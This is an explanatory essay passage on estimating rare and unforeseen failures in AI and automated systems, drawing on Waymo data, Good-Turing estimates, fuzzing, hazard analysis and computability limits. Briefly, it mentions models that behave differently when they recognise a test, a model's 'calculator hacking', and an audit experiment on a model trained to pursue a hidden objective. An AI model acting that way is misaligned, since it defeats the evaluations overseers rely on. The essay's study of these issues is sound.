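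A small sample can still mislead in either direction. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 4% above the human rate in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars had no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles, which its data hub shows as a 100% reduction. Human drivers would have had about two such crashes on average over that distance, so an equally dangerous fleet would have had about a 15% chance of having none.

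Waymo's crash record does not refute Kalra and Paddock, because they asked what test driving could show before release, and Waymo gathered its evidence by running a taxi service. Waymo says it uses other means, including simulation and a structured safety argument, to decide whether each new software version is ready, and checks those decisions against the crash record afterwards.

### What earlier evidence adds

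The 95% bound means only that a clean run would be unlikely if the true rate were higher. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the true rate is lower. Giving the rate itself a probability requires stating a belief about it from before the test, which Bayesian inference then combines with the results.

Littlewood and Strigini describe the prior belief with two numbers, a and b. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another t hours is

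((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ

For an observer who starts with no relevant knowledge, this reduces to t₀ / (t₀ + t). After any failure-free period, she can therefore give even odds that the system will run for at least as long again without failing. She needs to observe a billion failure-free hours before she can give even odds on another billion.

The formula applies equally to conversations instead of hours. If an assistant completes a million test conversations without a serious failure, an observer with no prior belief gives it about a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing ten billion more without one.

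Suppose the company's previous assistant handled a billion clean conversations, and the company treats this record as the new assistant's own. That corresponds to a = 1 and b = one billion. The chance of ten billion clean conversations is 9.09% before any testing and 9.10% after a million clean tests. The result depends almost entirely on the prior belief, and therefore on whether the two assistants are alike.

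Littlewood and Strigini doubt that people can usually justify a strong prior belief about software. Nobody has a good measure of how similar two programs are, or of how much a small difference matters. A good record on previous projects does not help much. If we knew nothing about a development method beforehand and it has succeeded ten times out of ten, the chance that it succeeds next time is only 11 in 12. The remaining 1 in 12 chance of failure is far higher than one in a billion.

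An expert may also be unable to state her whole prior belief. She may be fairly sure that a program is sound but have no idea how often it would fail if it were not. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) think expert judgement will inevitably keep a role in safety arguments, and look for a rigorous way to use such partial beliefs. In conservative Bayesian inference, the expert states only the beliefs she can defend, and the analyst makes the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with them.

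Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that the assistant can never fail seriously, has no view about the other 10%, and then sees it pass a million tests. A common fault would probably have shown up in the tests, and an extremely rare one would hardly affect the next conversation. The worst case lies between these, at a failure rate of about one in a million. An assistant with that rate would pass all the tests about 37% of the time, so passing them reduces the engineer's doubt from 10% to about 4%. The chance that the next conversation fails is then at most 4% of one in a million, or about one in 25 million. The observer with no prior belief would put it at one in a million.

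The result is weaker for ten billion conversations, where the worst case is a rarer fault, such as the assistant's actual one-in-a-hundred-million failure. The test would miss this fault 99% of the time, and the fault would then almost certainly cause a failure in use. The engineer can promise about a 90% chance of no serious failure, the same chance she gave it before the test.

Engineers who have checked a small program line by line might justifiably be 90% confident that it is perfect, but it is hard to see what would justify the same confidence in a language model. *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, a thesis on this style of reasoning, suggests that very conservative results can still serve as a warning to regulators when someone makes a bolder claim based on less rigorous reasoning.

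### Testing the dangerous cases more often

Testers who know where failures are likely can do much better than sampling at random. In importance sampling, they deliberately test the risky situations more often than these occur in real use, then correct for the excess. Each test gets a weight:

weight = frequency of the situation in real use / frequency of the situation in the test

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed tests, divided by the total number of tests.

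Suppose the assistant fails only when someone asks about combining medicines. Such questions make up one in 10,000 real conversations, and the assistant gets one in 10,000 of them seriously wrong, so the overall failure rate is one in a hundred million. A random sample of a million conversations would contain about a hundred of these questions and almost certainly no failures.

If the testers ask about combining medicines in half of their million conversations, they should see about 50 failures. They ask these questions 5,000 times as often as users do, so each failure gets a weight of 1/5,000. The weights add up to 0.01, and dividing that by the million conversations gives the correct failure rate of one in a hundred million. The estimate will typically be within about 14% of the truth. Ordinary sampling would need about five billion conversations to be as accurate.

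The correction depends on knowing how often users ask about combining medicines. If the true share is twice what the testers assumed, the real failure rate is twice their estimate. People who write hostile prompts seldom know how often users would send them, so they cannot reweight their results this way.

Importance sampling can also produce a badly wrong estimate if the testers misjudge where failures occur. Suppose the assistant also fails in one in ten million of all its other conversations. The true overall rate is then eleven times higher, but half a million tests of those conversations would probably show no failures, and the testers would report a figure that is precise but far too low. If they leave out a situation completely, its failures cannot affect the estimate, however common they are.

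The method also needs some actual failures. If even the risky cases produce none, testers may try to extrapolate from near-failures, which requires further assumptions about the tail of the distribution.

### When the assumptions fail

All these calculations treat the tests as independent, but test cases often resemble each other. Suppose the million test conversations are 1,000 scenarios with 1,000 small variations of each, such as different names and spellings. If the assistant responds the same way to every variation of a scenario, the company has run only 1,000 informative tests. The upper bound on the failure rate is then three in a thousand instead of three in a million.

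The input distribution also has to stay the same. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability is defined only for a particular environment, and that the same operating system can be much more dependable at one site than at another. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven few miles, and its cities have had no appreciable snow. Its 271 million miles therefore provide little evidence of how its cars would perform on a freeway in a blizzard.

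Driving on the same roads may not mean the same exposure to injury. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger. When an empty car crashes, fewer people are at risk of injury. Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anybody is on board, and that crashes with an inflated airbag have fallen about as much as crashes with injuries. This is a good reply, but it doesn't settle exactly how much the cars reduce injuries.

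The most awkward requirement for software is that the system itself must not change. In a 2025 message that Derek Jones quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), Strigini again noted that the RAND calculation assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used". Waymo's total combines many software versions, which the company defends as normal practice in road safety research. This is a sensible way to judge the service as a whole, but it does not establish the failure rate of the current version. An AI model that behaves differently when it recognises a test also violates the assumption, even if it is never updated.

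A system's earlier record does not automatically apply once the system has been repaired, as a recent case shows. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars had driven past school buses that were stopped with their red lights flashing. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the US road safety regulator began examining in November 2026 whether the remedy had worked. Most of the reported incidents had happened after the date Waymo gave for having the new software fully in place. The repair may still have helped, because the number of incidents also depends on how much the cars drive and how closely people watch them.

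Finally, somebody has to recognise each failure. If a grader misses half of them, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles from 3/n to 6/n. A grader that wrongly flags one good conversation in 10,000 would produce about a hundred false alarms in a million tests, and people would have to check every flagged conversation to find any real failures. The count also leaves out any kind of failure that the grader has no instructions to look for.

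Even car crashes, which seem easier to count than bad advice, were hard for IIHS to count. It removed hundreds of duplicate records, then incidents that did not belong in the comparison, such as those in which the automation was not engaged. That left 736 crashes on public roads involving self-driving cars from several companies. Companies had reported incidents as minor as a scraped undercarriage, and IIHS judged only 22% of the 736 crashes serious enough that a driver would probably have told the police. Counting all of them would have made the crash rate several times higher.

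It can also be unclear whether to count a death. *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (CBS News, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a car struck a man in Dallas and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. A comparison with the overall human death rate should include his death, because that rate includes deaths regardless of blame, but an engineer looking for software faults might reasonably leave it out. Crash rates would also have missed the driving fault in the school bus incidents, which was serious enough for a recall, because Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions.

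## Methods for failures nobody has listed

A test can provide some information even about failures nobody thought of beforehand, as long as somebody recognises them when they occur. If testers were still finding new kinds of failure on the last day of testing, there are probably more to come, and statisticians can roughly quantify this.

### Kinds seen exactly once

Suppose graders read a million test conversations with an assistant and sort its failures into kinds, adding a new kind whenever they meet something unfamiliar. Some kinds turn up dozens of times, but six turn up exactly once. The missing mass is the total probability of all the kinds that have not turned up at all. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a simple estimate of it, now called the Good-Turing estimate because he built on an idea of Alan Turing's:

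missing mass ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of observations

In this case, the chance that a use of the assistant produces a kind of failure the company's graders never saw is six in a million. If people use the assistant ten billion times, the company should expect about 60,000 such failures.

This works because the next conversation after the test is in almost the same position as one removed at random from the million and compared with the rest. Exactly six of the million conversations contain a kind of failure that appears in no other, so the removed conversation has a six in a million chance of being one of them. The chance that the next conversation contains a new kind of failure is therefore about six in a million.

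Mossel and Ohannessian (2015) give the algebra in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*. A kind with probability p turns up exactly once in n observations with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all kinds and dividing by n gives the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the average missing mass after n − 1 observations. This result does not require knowing how many kinds exist.

The estimate is rough when it depends on so few cases. Another million conversations could easily have produced three such kinds or ten, which would change the forecast to 30,000 failures or 100,000. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a formal guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz that holds whatever the true probabilities are. For a million conversations, it places the missing mass within about half a percentage point of the estimate, with 95% confidence. Over ten billion conversations,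 that margin amounts to 50 million failures, so the guarantee doesn't help with rare ones.

Mossel and Ohannessian proved that for any method of estimating the missing mass, there is some set of probabilities for which the percentage error does not reliably shrink as the sample grows. Their proof uses pairs of cases that can produce identical samples even though the missing mass is 40% larger in one than in the other. However, Good-Turing becomes accurate in percentage terms if the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that very many rare kinds share a substantial part of the probability.

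If the graders find no failures, the estimate is zero, which isn't credible. The zero-failure bound of three in a million is then the better guide, and it also covers unlisted kinds of failure if the graders would have recognised them.

### Species of program behaviour

Programmers use the same estimate in fuzzing, which is running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares a fuzzer to an ecologist who catches insects in a rain forest and wants to know how much of its wildlife she has missed. The species correspond to the different paths an input can take through the program's code.

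In Böhme's main example, a fuzzer ran an image-processing library on 63.6 million inputs in 12 hours without a crash. During that time, 447 paths were taken by only one input each, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about seven in a million. An input that caused a crash would also have to take a new path, so the chance of a crash was at most about seven in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had a single input, and the estimate had fallen below one in a million.

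A related formula, which also uses the number of paths seen exactly twice, estimates the total number of paths. It gave about 6,400 after 12 hours and about 5,200 after a day. A week of fuzzing found 5,392 paths, so the later estimate was too low and the earlier one was probably too high.

Böhme then ran ten 100-hour campaigns on each of six programs. The estimated chance of finding something new was similar across campaigns on the same program, which suggests that it measures something real. For a library that reads XML files, the formula implied that the fuzzer had found only two-thirds of the paths after 100 hours. When Böhme let those campaigns run for 33 days, the average number of paths rose from about 7,700 to 10,800.

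But some campaigns looked finished when they were not. One campaign on the image library seemed to have levelled off at around 2,000 paths, then jumped to about 2,500 after some 65 hours. This can happen when an input contains the exact value that a program checks for before it runs another part of its code. Until then, the results give no information about that part.

Later studies found large errors in both directions. Many fuzzers adapt as they run, making small changes to inputs that have already reached new parts of the program. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that standard estimates substantially understate the risk for these fuzzers, because their chance of finding a given bug rises over time. An engineer who relied on such an estimate might stop testing far too early.

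For fuzzers that don't learn, Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, found the opposite problem, overestimation. In four programs with real bugs, the average error ranged from 124 to 3,557 times the true risk of hitting a new bug. The estimates were too high because most unexplored code contains no bug, and because one unusual run can pass through a thousand pieces of new code, each of which counts as seen once. Lee and Böhme's correction counts that run only once, which cut the average errors to between 39 and 348 times the true risk. Overestimating the risk is safer than underestimating it, but it still wastes a lot of testing time.

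### What the sample could not contain

Böhme notes that his statistical claims hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate. The same restriction applies to any use of Good-Turing. If an automatic braking system is tested on roads without manhole covers, the estimate may fall towards zero. That could be correct for those roads, but it provides no information about false radar reflections on roads with manhole covers.

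The graders also have to recognise a new failure when they see it. If it has never occurred to them that flattering a user could do harm, they will read a thousand flattering answers without adding flattery to their list of failures. Good-Turing therefore covers only the part of ignorance that consists of failures nobody predicted but somebody would notice.

The answer also depends on how finely the graders divide failures into kinds. Wrong doses could count as one kind, or as a separate kind for each medicine, and the finer list will usually have more kinds seen only once. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows this with data from motion sensors worn during everyday activities. Sorting one set of recordings by activity gave 14 kinds of situation. Adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78.

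With a still finer division, about 95% of the data fell into situations with fewer than five examples. Pal and colleagues got the same figure from 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis, and take the agreement as evidence that the problem is general. This is weak evidence, since dividing a small dataset finely enough will produce a high figure. A sensible rule for the graders would be to treat two failures as the same kind if the same repair would fix both, and to settle this before they start counting.

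### Searching for hazards on paper

To find failures outside the sample, engineers have to think of situations they have not observed. Several methods make this more systematic than brainstorming.

In failure mode and effects analysis, an engineer asks how each part of a system could fail and works out what would follow. The radar in a braking system, for instance, might stop detecting objects or report one that isn't there. Fault tree analysis starts from an accident, such as hitting a pedestrian, and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it. As with separately written programs, the engineer can't assume that the parts fail independently. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van, for example, is hidden from both the radar and the camera.

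Both methods work best when accidents come from broken parts. Burton and McDermid consider them insufficient for automated driving, where parts that each work as designed may still cause a crash in combination. The engineer Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, for such cases. It treats an accident as a failure of control. Analysts decide which losses they want to prevent, then draw a diagram of who or what controls what, including people and organisations. Finally, they ask how each control action could be unsafe even if nothing is broken.

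Take an AI system that renews prescriptions, where the loss to prevent is harm to a patient and the control action is "renew". STPA has four standard questions about it:

1. Could it be dangerous not to renew? A patient might suddenly stop taking a heart drug.
2. Could it be dangerous to renew? Another doctor may have since prescribed a medicine that reacts badly with this one.
3. Could the renewal come at the wrong time or in the wrong order? The patient may already have run out.
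4. Could renewals go on too long or stop too soon? The patient might take a drug for years after the need for it has passed.

The analysts then look for ways each of these could happen. Renewals might go on too long because the AI has access to the pharmacy's records but nobody examines the patient. The software would be working correctly, and the remedy would be a rule requiring a doctor to see the patient after a certain number of renewals.

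Doctors in Utah have raised the same problem about a pilot programme in which an AI renews prescriptions. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) warned that patients who keep renewing without an assessment could stay on outdated or inferior treatment "for months or years", and recommended suspending the programme immediately. The doctors apparently recognised this risk without using STPA, but its four questions can lead a team with less medical experience to the same concern before release.

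The analysis can only be as complete as the diagram. If the analysts leave out the other doctor, they won't find the clash between medicines, whatever questions they ask. Burton and McDermid make this point about such methods in general, and add that STPA studies of automated driving have mostly covered the technology and its operators, leaving out management and regulation.

### Known and unknown driving scenarios

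ISO 21448, the safety standard for cars, combines hazard analysis with testing. It divides driving scenarios according to whether the engineers know about them and whether the car handles them safely. Here is how this might look for an automatic braking system:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car ahead stops on a dry road, and the system brakes in time | Low sun blinds the camera |
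| Unknown | The car passes an unusual trailer that nobody tested, and the system copes | A manhole cover causes a false reflection that nobody has noticed yet |

Engineers deal with known unsafe scenarios by changing the design or by restricting where and when the system operates. They try to find unknown unsafe scenarios through analysis and test driving.

The standard sets no threshold for the unknowns that remain. This matters because, as Burton and McDermid argue, such complex systems will always have some. These will be the hardest to predict because they arise from interactions between the car's state and its surroundings. Good-Turing could help a manufacturer estimate how often drivers will meet new triggering conditions on similar roads, but somebody still has to decide what rate is acceptable.

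Burton and McDermid mention a target, suggested by European regulators, of one hazardous event per ten million hours of driving. Under the zero-failure bound, demonstrating this before release would take 30 million hours of driving without such an event. Burton and McDermid favour having a regulator check data from cars in use against the target. If one manufacturer misses it, the regulator can work with that company, but if all of them miss it by a similar amount, the technical rules may be at fault.

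### Auditors with an open brief

AI developers can also ask people to examine a finished model and report anything that seems wrong. These auditors may notice behaviour that is not on any checklist, such as the "calculator hacking" that OpenAI discovered in one of its models.

Anthropic tested how well this works in 2025 by training a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asking four teams to investigate the model without knowing what the objective was. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and failed. Anthropic later gave the task to an AI agent, which succeeded in 13% of its investigations. Pooling the findings of many investigations raised the success rate to 42%.

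AI auditors are cheap enough to run thousands of times, so even a low success rate can be useful. But in this experiment, somebody had planted a problem and could check the answers. If an auditor finds nothing in a real audit, the model may be sound or the auditor may have missed a problem.

Good-Turing is not much help here, because auditors, like the fuzzers that learn, follow up whatever looks promising instead of sampling conversations at random. Comparing two teams that work separately can give a rough estimate of how many kinds of failure both have missed. Suppose one team finds 20 kinds and the other finds 15, with ten on both lists. The first team found two-thirds of what the second team found. If it also found two-thirds of everything, there are about 30 kinds in total, and five are on neither list. This estimate is probably too low, since both teams will tend to find the failures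 that are easy to find, especially if both consist of copies of the same AI model.

### Designing for what remains

Engineers have to assume that even a thorough search for possible failures missed something. The oldest precaution is a safety margin. A builder who makes a floor twice as strong as the calculations require does not need to know whether the extra load will come from a party, a leaking roof or a mistake in the calculations. One margin covers them all because they all act on the floor through weight. A comparable margin is hard to find for a language model, because its unforeseen failures share no single quantity that a developer could allow for.

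It is easier to limit what the system can do. The AI company Nolla Health has a system that prescribes acne treatments, and the company says the system can choose only from treatments approved in advance. With that limit, the system cannot prescribe an opioid, even if it reasons in ways that nobody expects.

Resilience can also come from a separate monitor that watches the main system and takes over in an emergency, for example by stopping a car. The main difficulty, according to Burton and McDermid, is that the monitor has to recognise dangers the main system has missed. If the same people design both from the same list of hazards, they may well leave the same gaps in each.

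Staged release limits how many people an unforeseen failure can affect before somebody notices it. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Utah has approved Nolla Health's system to write first prescriptions under physicians' oversight. According to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026), the pilot lasts one year, and a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before they receive it. In the next stage, with 500 patients, the AI prescribes on its own and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians review a sample every week. The pilot covers only creams and other skin treatments, and excludes severe acne.

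If none of the 100 cases in the first stage has a serious error, the zero-failure bound on the error rate is about 3%. For 500 clean cases, it is 0.6%. An error that affects one patient in a thousand would have about a 90% chance of not appearing in the first stage and a 61% chance of not appearing in the second. After that, physicians would see the error only if an affected case was in their weekly sample.

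The definition of a clean case also matters. Nolla Health says clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations. If they disagree with nearly 4%, the chance of 100 consecutive cases without a disagreement is less than 2%. The reviewers therefore must decide which disagreements are errors and which are differences of opinion. They should also record each new kind of problem. If five kinds turned up once each among the 500 patients, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next patient's case reveals another new kind would be about 1%.

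Public Citizen (2026), an American consumer group, complained to Utah officials in May, before this pilot began, that such designs make human review "episodic rather than continuous". That is a fair description, and 600 patients is not many. But the case for relaxing the review also depends on how much harm an error can do. A patient who gets a rash from an unsuitable cream can usually stop using it, but the same evidence would be far too weak to justify relaxing review for a heart drug. A physician who reviews a prescription the next day also cannot see harms that take months to appear.

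The most serious objection to staged release is that some surprises cannot be undone. A developer cannot recall published weights, however few people have downloaded them. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off, but if the model has already given somebody workable instructions for a biological weapon, that person will still have them. In such cases, the first failure may be the catastrophe that the early stages were supposed to prevent.

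Oehmen and Kwakkel list the precautionary principle among the responses to ignorance when the people affected disagree about values. Under this principle, a lack of proof that something is dangerous does not justify going ahead if the harm could be severe or irreversible. Applied strictly, it would block almost any new system, because nobody can rule out unknown harms. Delay can also do irreversible harm, for example to patients who go without treatment in the meantime. The principle is more persuasive as a reason to choose a form of release that is easier to reverse, such as keeping a new model on the company's own servers until there is more experience with it.

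## Computation and chaos: when a complete description is not enough

Even with a complete description of a system, engineers may be unable to work out what it will do. Some questions about programs are undecidable, meaning no general method can answer them in every case. Others are intractable, meaning a method exists but would take far too long. In a chaotic system, the calculation may be quick, but any error in the starting values grows until the forecast is useless.

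### Why no program can check every program

A program halts if it eventually finishes. Some programs never do, usually because they get stuck in a loop, and programmers would like a checker that could identify all of them in advance. Work that the British mathematician Alan Turing published in 1937 implies that nobody can write one. The proof starts by assuming that such a checker exists.

1. Suppose the checker takes the text of any program, together with an input, and always gives a correct answer, either "halts" or "runs for ever".
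2. Build the checker into a new program, Contrary. Given the text of a program, Contrary runs the checker to find out whether that program would halt with its own text as input. If the answer is "halts", Contrary enters an endless loop. If the answer is "runs for ever", Contrary stops.
3. Now run Contrary on its own text. If the checker's answer is "halts", Contrary loops for ever. If the answer is "runs for ever", Contrary stops.

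The checker is wrong either way, so no checker can always be right. Correcting its answer for Contrary would not help, because the corrected checker is a different program, and somebody could build a new Contrary around it.

In 1951 the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to almost any question about a program's behaviour. By Rice's theorem, if some programs have a certain behaviour and others lack it, no checker can correctly decide for every program whether it has that behaviour. The theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains the word "delete", which are easy to answer.

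Suppose a hospital wants a checker that can tell whether any given program will ever delete a patient's record. For any program, we can write a second one that runs the first without access to patient records, and deletes a record only if the first one halts. A perfect checker could then tell us whether the first program halts by checking the second, so it would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

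### What the theorems leave open

Both theorems are about methods that must work for every program, so they do not show that any particular program is beyond analysis. An automatic tool called T2, for example, has proved that certain routines in Windows device drivers always finish. Such tools can exist because they do not have to reach an answer for every program. A cautious hospital could refuse to install any program that its checker fails to clear.

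The Collatz problem illustrates the difference between a family of questions and one member of it. The rule is to halve a whole number if it is even, or triple it and add one if it is odd. The problem is whether repeating this rule eventually takes every positive whole number to 1. *Exploring Collatz Dynamics with Human-LLM Collaboration* (2026) describes John Conway's 1972 proof that generalised rules of this kind can imitate any computer program, so no method can settle the halting question for all of them. This does not imply that the question about the original rule is impossible to settle.

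The theorems also assume unlimited memory. A machine with a fixed memory and no outside input has a limited number of possible states, so it must eventually halt or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. Watching it for long enough would therefore always reveal whether it halts. But a memory of just a million bits has about 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰ possible states, so this could take far longer than the age of the universe.

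A language model does a limited amount of arithmetic for each piece of text it produces, and developers limit the length of its answers, so it always halts. If they also limit the length of the prompt, the number of possible inputs is finite. In principle, a computer could then test whether any prompt can lead the model to recommend a fatal dose, if somebody had defined "recommend a fatal dose" exactly. But with 100,000 possible word pieces, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts that are 1,000 pieces long, which is too many to test. The number of cases, rather than Rice's theorem, rules out this exhaustive check, and it is one reason why large neural networks are hard to verify.

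### Systems with no known shortcut

Even if a program is sure to finish, one may want its result sooner than the program can produce it. This is sometimes possible. Astronomers, for example, can use a formula to find where a planet will be in a century without calculating its motion step by step. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Stephen Wolfram calls the absence of such a shortcut "computational irreducibility". To learn what an irreducible system will do, one effectively has to go through every step.

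His main examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of black and white cells, with a rule that produces the next row. The colour of each new cell depends on the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. These three cells can be coloured in eight ways, and a rule assigns black or white to each way, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules.

Rule 30 makes a new cell black if exactly one of these two statements is true:

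- The cell above and to the left is black.
- At least one of the other two cells, directly above or above and to the right, is black.

When Rule 30 starts from a single black cell, its first four rows are 1, 111, 11001 and 1101111, where 1 is black and 0 is white. The left side of the growing triangle shows some regularity, but the middle column looks like a series of coin tosses. Wolfram explains in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* that finding the nth cell of this column by running the rule takes about n² updates, so the millionth cell would take about a trillion.

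Rule 150 has a shortcut for the column next to its middle one. A cell in that column is black if its row number, written in binary, ends in an odd number of zeros. Finding the cell's colour in row one million means inspecting at most 20 binary digits.

Wolfram suspects that Rule 30 has no comparable shortcut, but has not proved it. In 2019 he offered $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions about the middle column, including this one. Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a website about the problem, listed all three as open in October 2026. The method for Rule 150 needs only a simple machine that has a handful of internal states and reads the row number's binary digits from the right. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) shows that any such machine for Rule 30's middle column would need at least 8,191 states, though a different kind of shortcut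 might still exist.

Wolfram argues more generally that a predictor must outrun the system it predicts, so it must be capable of more sophisticated computation. He thinks this is usually impossible, because almost all systems whose behaviour is not obviously simple perform equally sophisticated computations. This is a conjecture. The evidence for it includes a proof that another automaton, Rule 110, is universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation from the right starting row. This shows only that suitable starting rows exist, as Wolfram points out, and does not determine how hard it is to predict what happens from one particular row. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) therefore reads too much into universality when it infers that nobody can predict Rule 110 without simulating each step.

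A stronger kind of result concerns parallel computing, in which many processors share the work. According to *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (2009), Neary and Woods proved that predicting Rule 110 is "P-complete", meaning that every problem a computer can solve in a reasonable time can be translated into a prediction about Rule 110. *Nontrivial Turmites are Turing-universal* (2017) explains that if a widely believed conjecture is true, there is no shortcut to simulating such a system, even with massively parallel computing.

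"No shortcut" is still a little too strong. *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete* applies a refined version of this theory to simple simulations of gases. It shows, again assuming a conjecture, that the time for a parallel prediction must grow at least roughly as fast as the square root of the number of steps. The theorem therefore does not rule out a parallel computer predicting a million steps of the gas in the time it takes to simulate a few thousand.

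### How much prediction irreducibility rules out

Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022) argues in *Setting the Demons Loose* that computational irreducibility rules out prediction only if prediction is held to the strictest standards. Wolfram's definition of irreducibility is imprecise, so Tabatabaei Ghomi considers several interpretations.

If irreducibility is a version of the halting problem, no single method works in every case, but different methods could still each cover many cases. Another interpretation compares how quickly the running times of algorithms grow. Suppose bacteria double in number every generation, starting from one. A program that adds the new bacteria one at a time needs 2ⁿ − 1 additions to reach generation n, whereas a program that doubles the total needs only n steps. But the program whose running time grows more slowly is only guaranteed to be faster when n is large enough. In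 one of Tabatabaei Ghomi's examples, the program with the worse growth is faster until about the tenth generation. A predictor that is eventually slower may therefore still be faster over the whole range that people need to predict.

Irreducibility also concerns exact results, but real forecasts are never perfectly exact or certain. A weather forecast can be useful without predicting the temperature to ten decimal places. Tabatabaei Ghomi concludes that an irreducible system could be predictable in every way that matters in practice.

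His best evidence comes from an experiment by the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, they tried to replace each of the 256 automata with a coarser description that treats groups of cells as single large cells. The coarser description had to follow a rule of its own, so that one could run it without going back to the individual cells. They succeeded for 240 of the automata.

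Rule 146, for instance, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided its cells into groups of three and counted a group as black only if all three cells were black. The groups follow Rule 128, under which a cell is black at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are black now. Solid black regions therefore shrink from both ends. A run of 30 black cells that fills ten groups will lose its last all-black group after 15 steps, and one can predict this without knowing anything about the chaotic-looking cells around it.

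However, the experiment does not fully support the conclusion that irreducible systems are predictable. Nobody has proved that Rule 146 is irreducible. Of the 256 rules, Israeli and Goldenfeld regarded only one that they could reduce to a predictable rule, Rule 110, as proven irreducible, and the prediction was trivial. The pattern 01010 (white, black, white, black, white) can appear in Rule 110's starting row but never in a later one. Israeli and Goldenfeld could not find a coarser description of Rule 30, and did not know whether this was because of limited computing power or something deeper.

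The trivial prediction about Rule 110 is rather encouraging for safety, though, because it is a prediction that something will never happen. The colours of five neighbouring cells depend on seven cells in the row above. Trying all 128 combinations of those seven proves that none produces 01010. This short check covers every possible starting row and any number of steps, even though Rule 110 is universal.

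A proof about Rule 30 also avoids simulation. In 1986, Erica Jen showed that no two of its columns can both end up repeating. For two neighbouring columns, the argument runs as follows:

1. Rule 30 also works sideways. If one knows the colours in two neighbouring columns, one can work out the column to their left.
2. If both columns repeat from some row onwards, the column to their left must repeat with the same period from that row onwards, and so must every column further left.
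3. A column far enough to the left is still white at that row, and stays white for more than a whole period. If it repeats, it must then stay white for ever.
4. But the triangle's black left edge moves one cell further left with every row and eventually reaches that column, which is a contradiction.

*Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) goes too far in arguing that irreducibility reflects our failure to identify the relevant variables. Its example is air in a room, where the molecules move in extremely complicated ways but a simple law relates pressure, volume and temperature. That law describes average behaviour and does not help anyone who needs to know where one molecule will go. A developer who wants to rule out a single fatal answer may be in a similar position. Tabatabaei Ghomi shows that irreducibility leaves room for approximate prediction, but someone still has to find an approximation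 that answers the specific question.

Running a simulation is a valid way to predict an event if the simulation finishes before the event happens. The philosopher Mark Bedau suggested that some people might not count this as prediction. Lohse (2025), in *Social Emergence and Unpredictability*, objects that such a restriction would exclude much of what scientists ordinarily call prediction.

### Yampolskiy's case that AI is unpredictable

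In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019) combines several of these ideas to argue that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict which actions a smarter-than-human system will take, even if they know its final goals. He accepts that people may still be able to predict its overall behaviour or forecast its actions better than chance.

Yampolskiy first cites Rice's theorem and Wolfram's irreducibility as related limits. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but a developer usually needs to understand just one. Irreducibility is unproved for most systems, and the developer could still run the program even if it held. Yampolskiy also quotes Rahwan and Cebrian, who write that we cannot verify that code will always satisfy desirable properties "unless we execute the code". But executing it may not be enough, because a program that has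 behaved well so far may fail later. It is also not always necessary, as the proofs about Rules 30 and 110 show.

Yampolskiy's own proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, she could make the same decisions herself and would therefore be just as smart. That contradicts his definition of a superintelligence as a system smarter than any person.

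Someone who can predict a system's decisions unaided can plausibly make those decisions too. Anyone who could always tell which move a chess grandmaster would play next could play equally well. But this doesn't hold for someone using tools. A child with a second copy of a chess program can predict the first copy's moves exactly, if both have the same settings and use no random numbers, and she may still be a terrible player. Yampolskiy could correctly reply that the child and her computer together play as well as the program. But engineers also work with computers, and the proof does not show that an engineer with a computer cannot predict the system.

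The proof also shows only that she cannot predict every decision. Suppose a superintelligence playing noughts and crosses cannot win on its next move, and its opponent threatens to complete a line. If it is trying not to lose, anybody can predict that it will block the line. A system's intelligence makes its actions hard to predict mainly when it has many options and can judge them better than we can.

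Yampolskiy's most convincing point is that one can know a capable system's goal without knowing what it will do. The developers of the chess computer Deep Blue and the game-playing program AlphaZero could not predict their systems' moves. They could predict only that the systems would play to win, and the systems did win. In such cases, the outcome can be easier to predict than the moves that lead to it.

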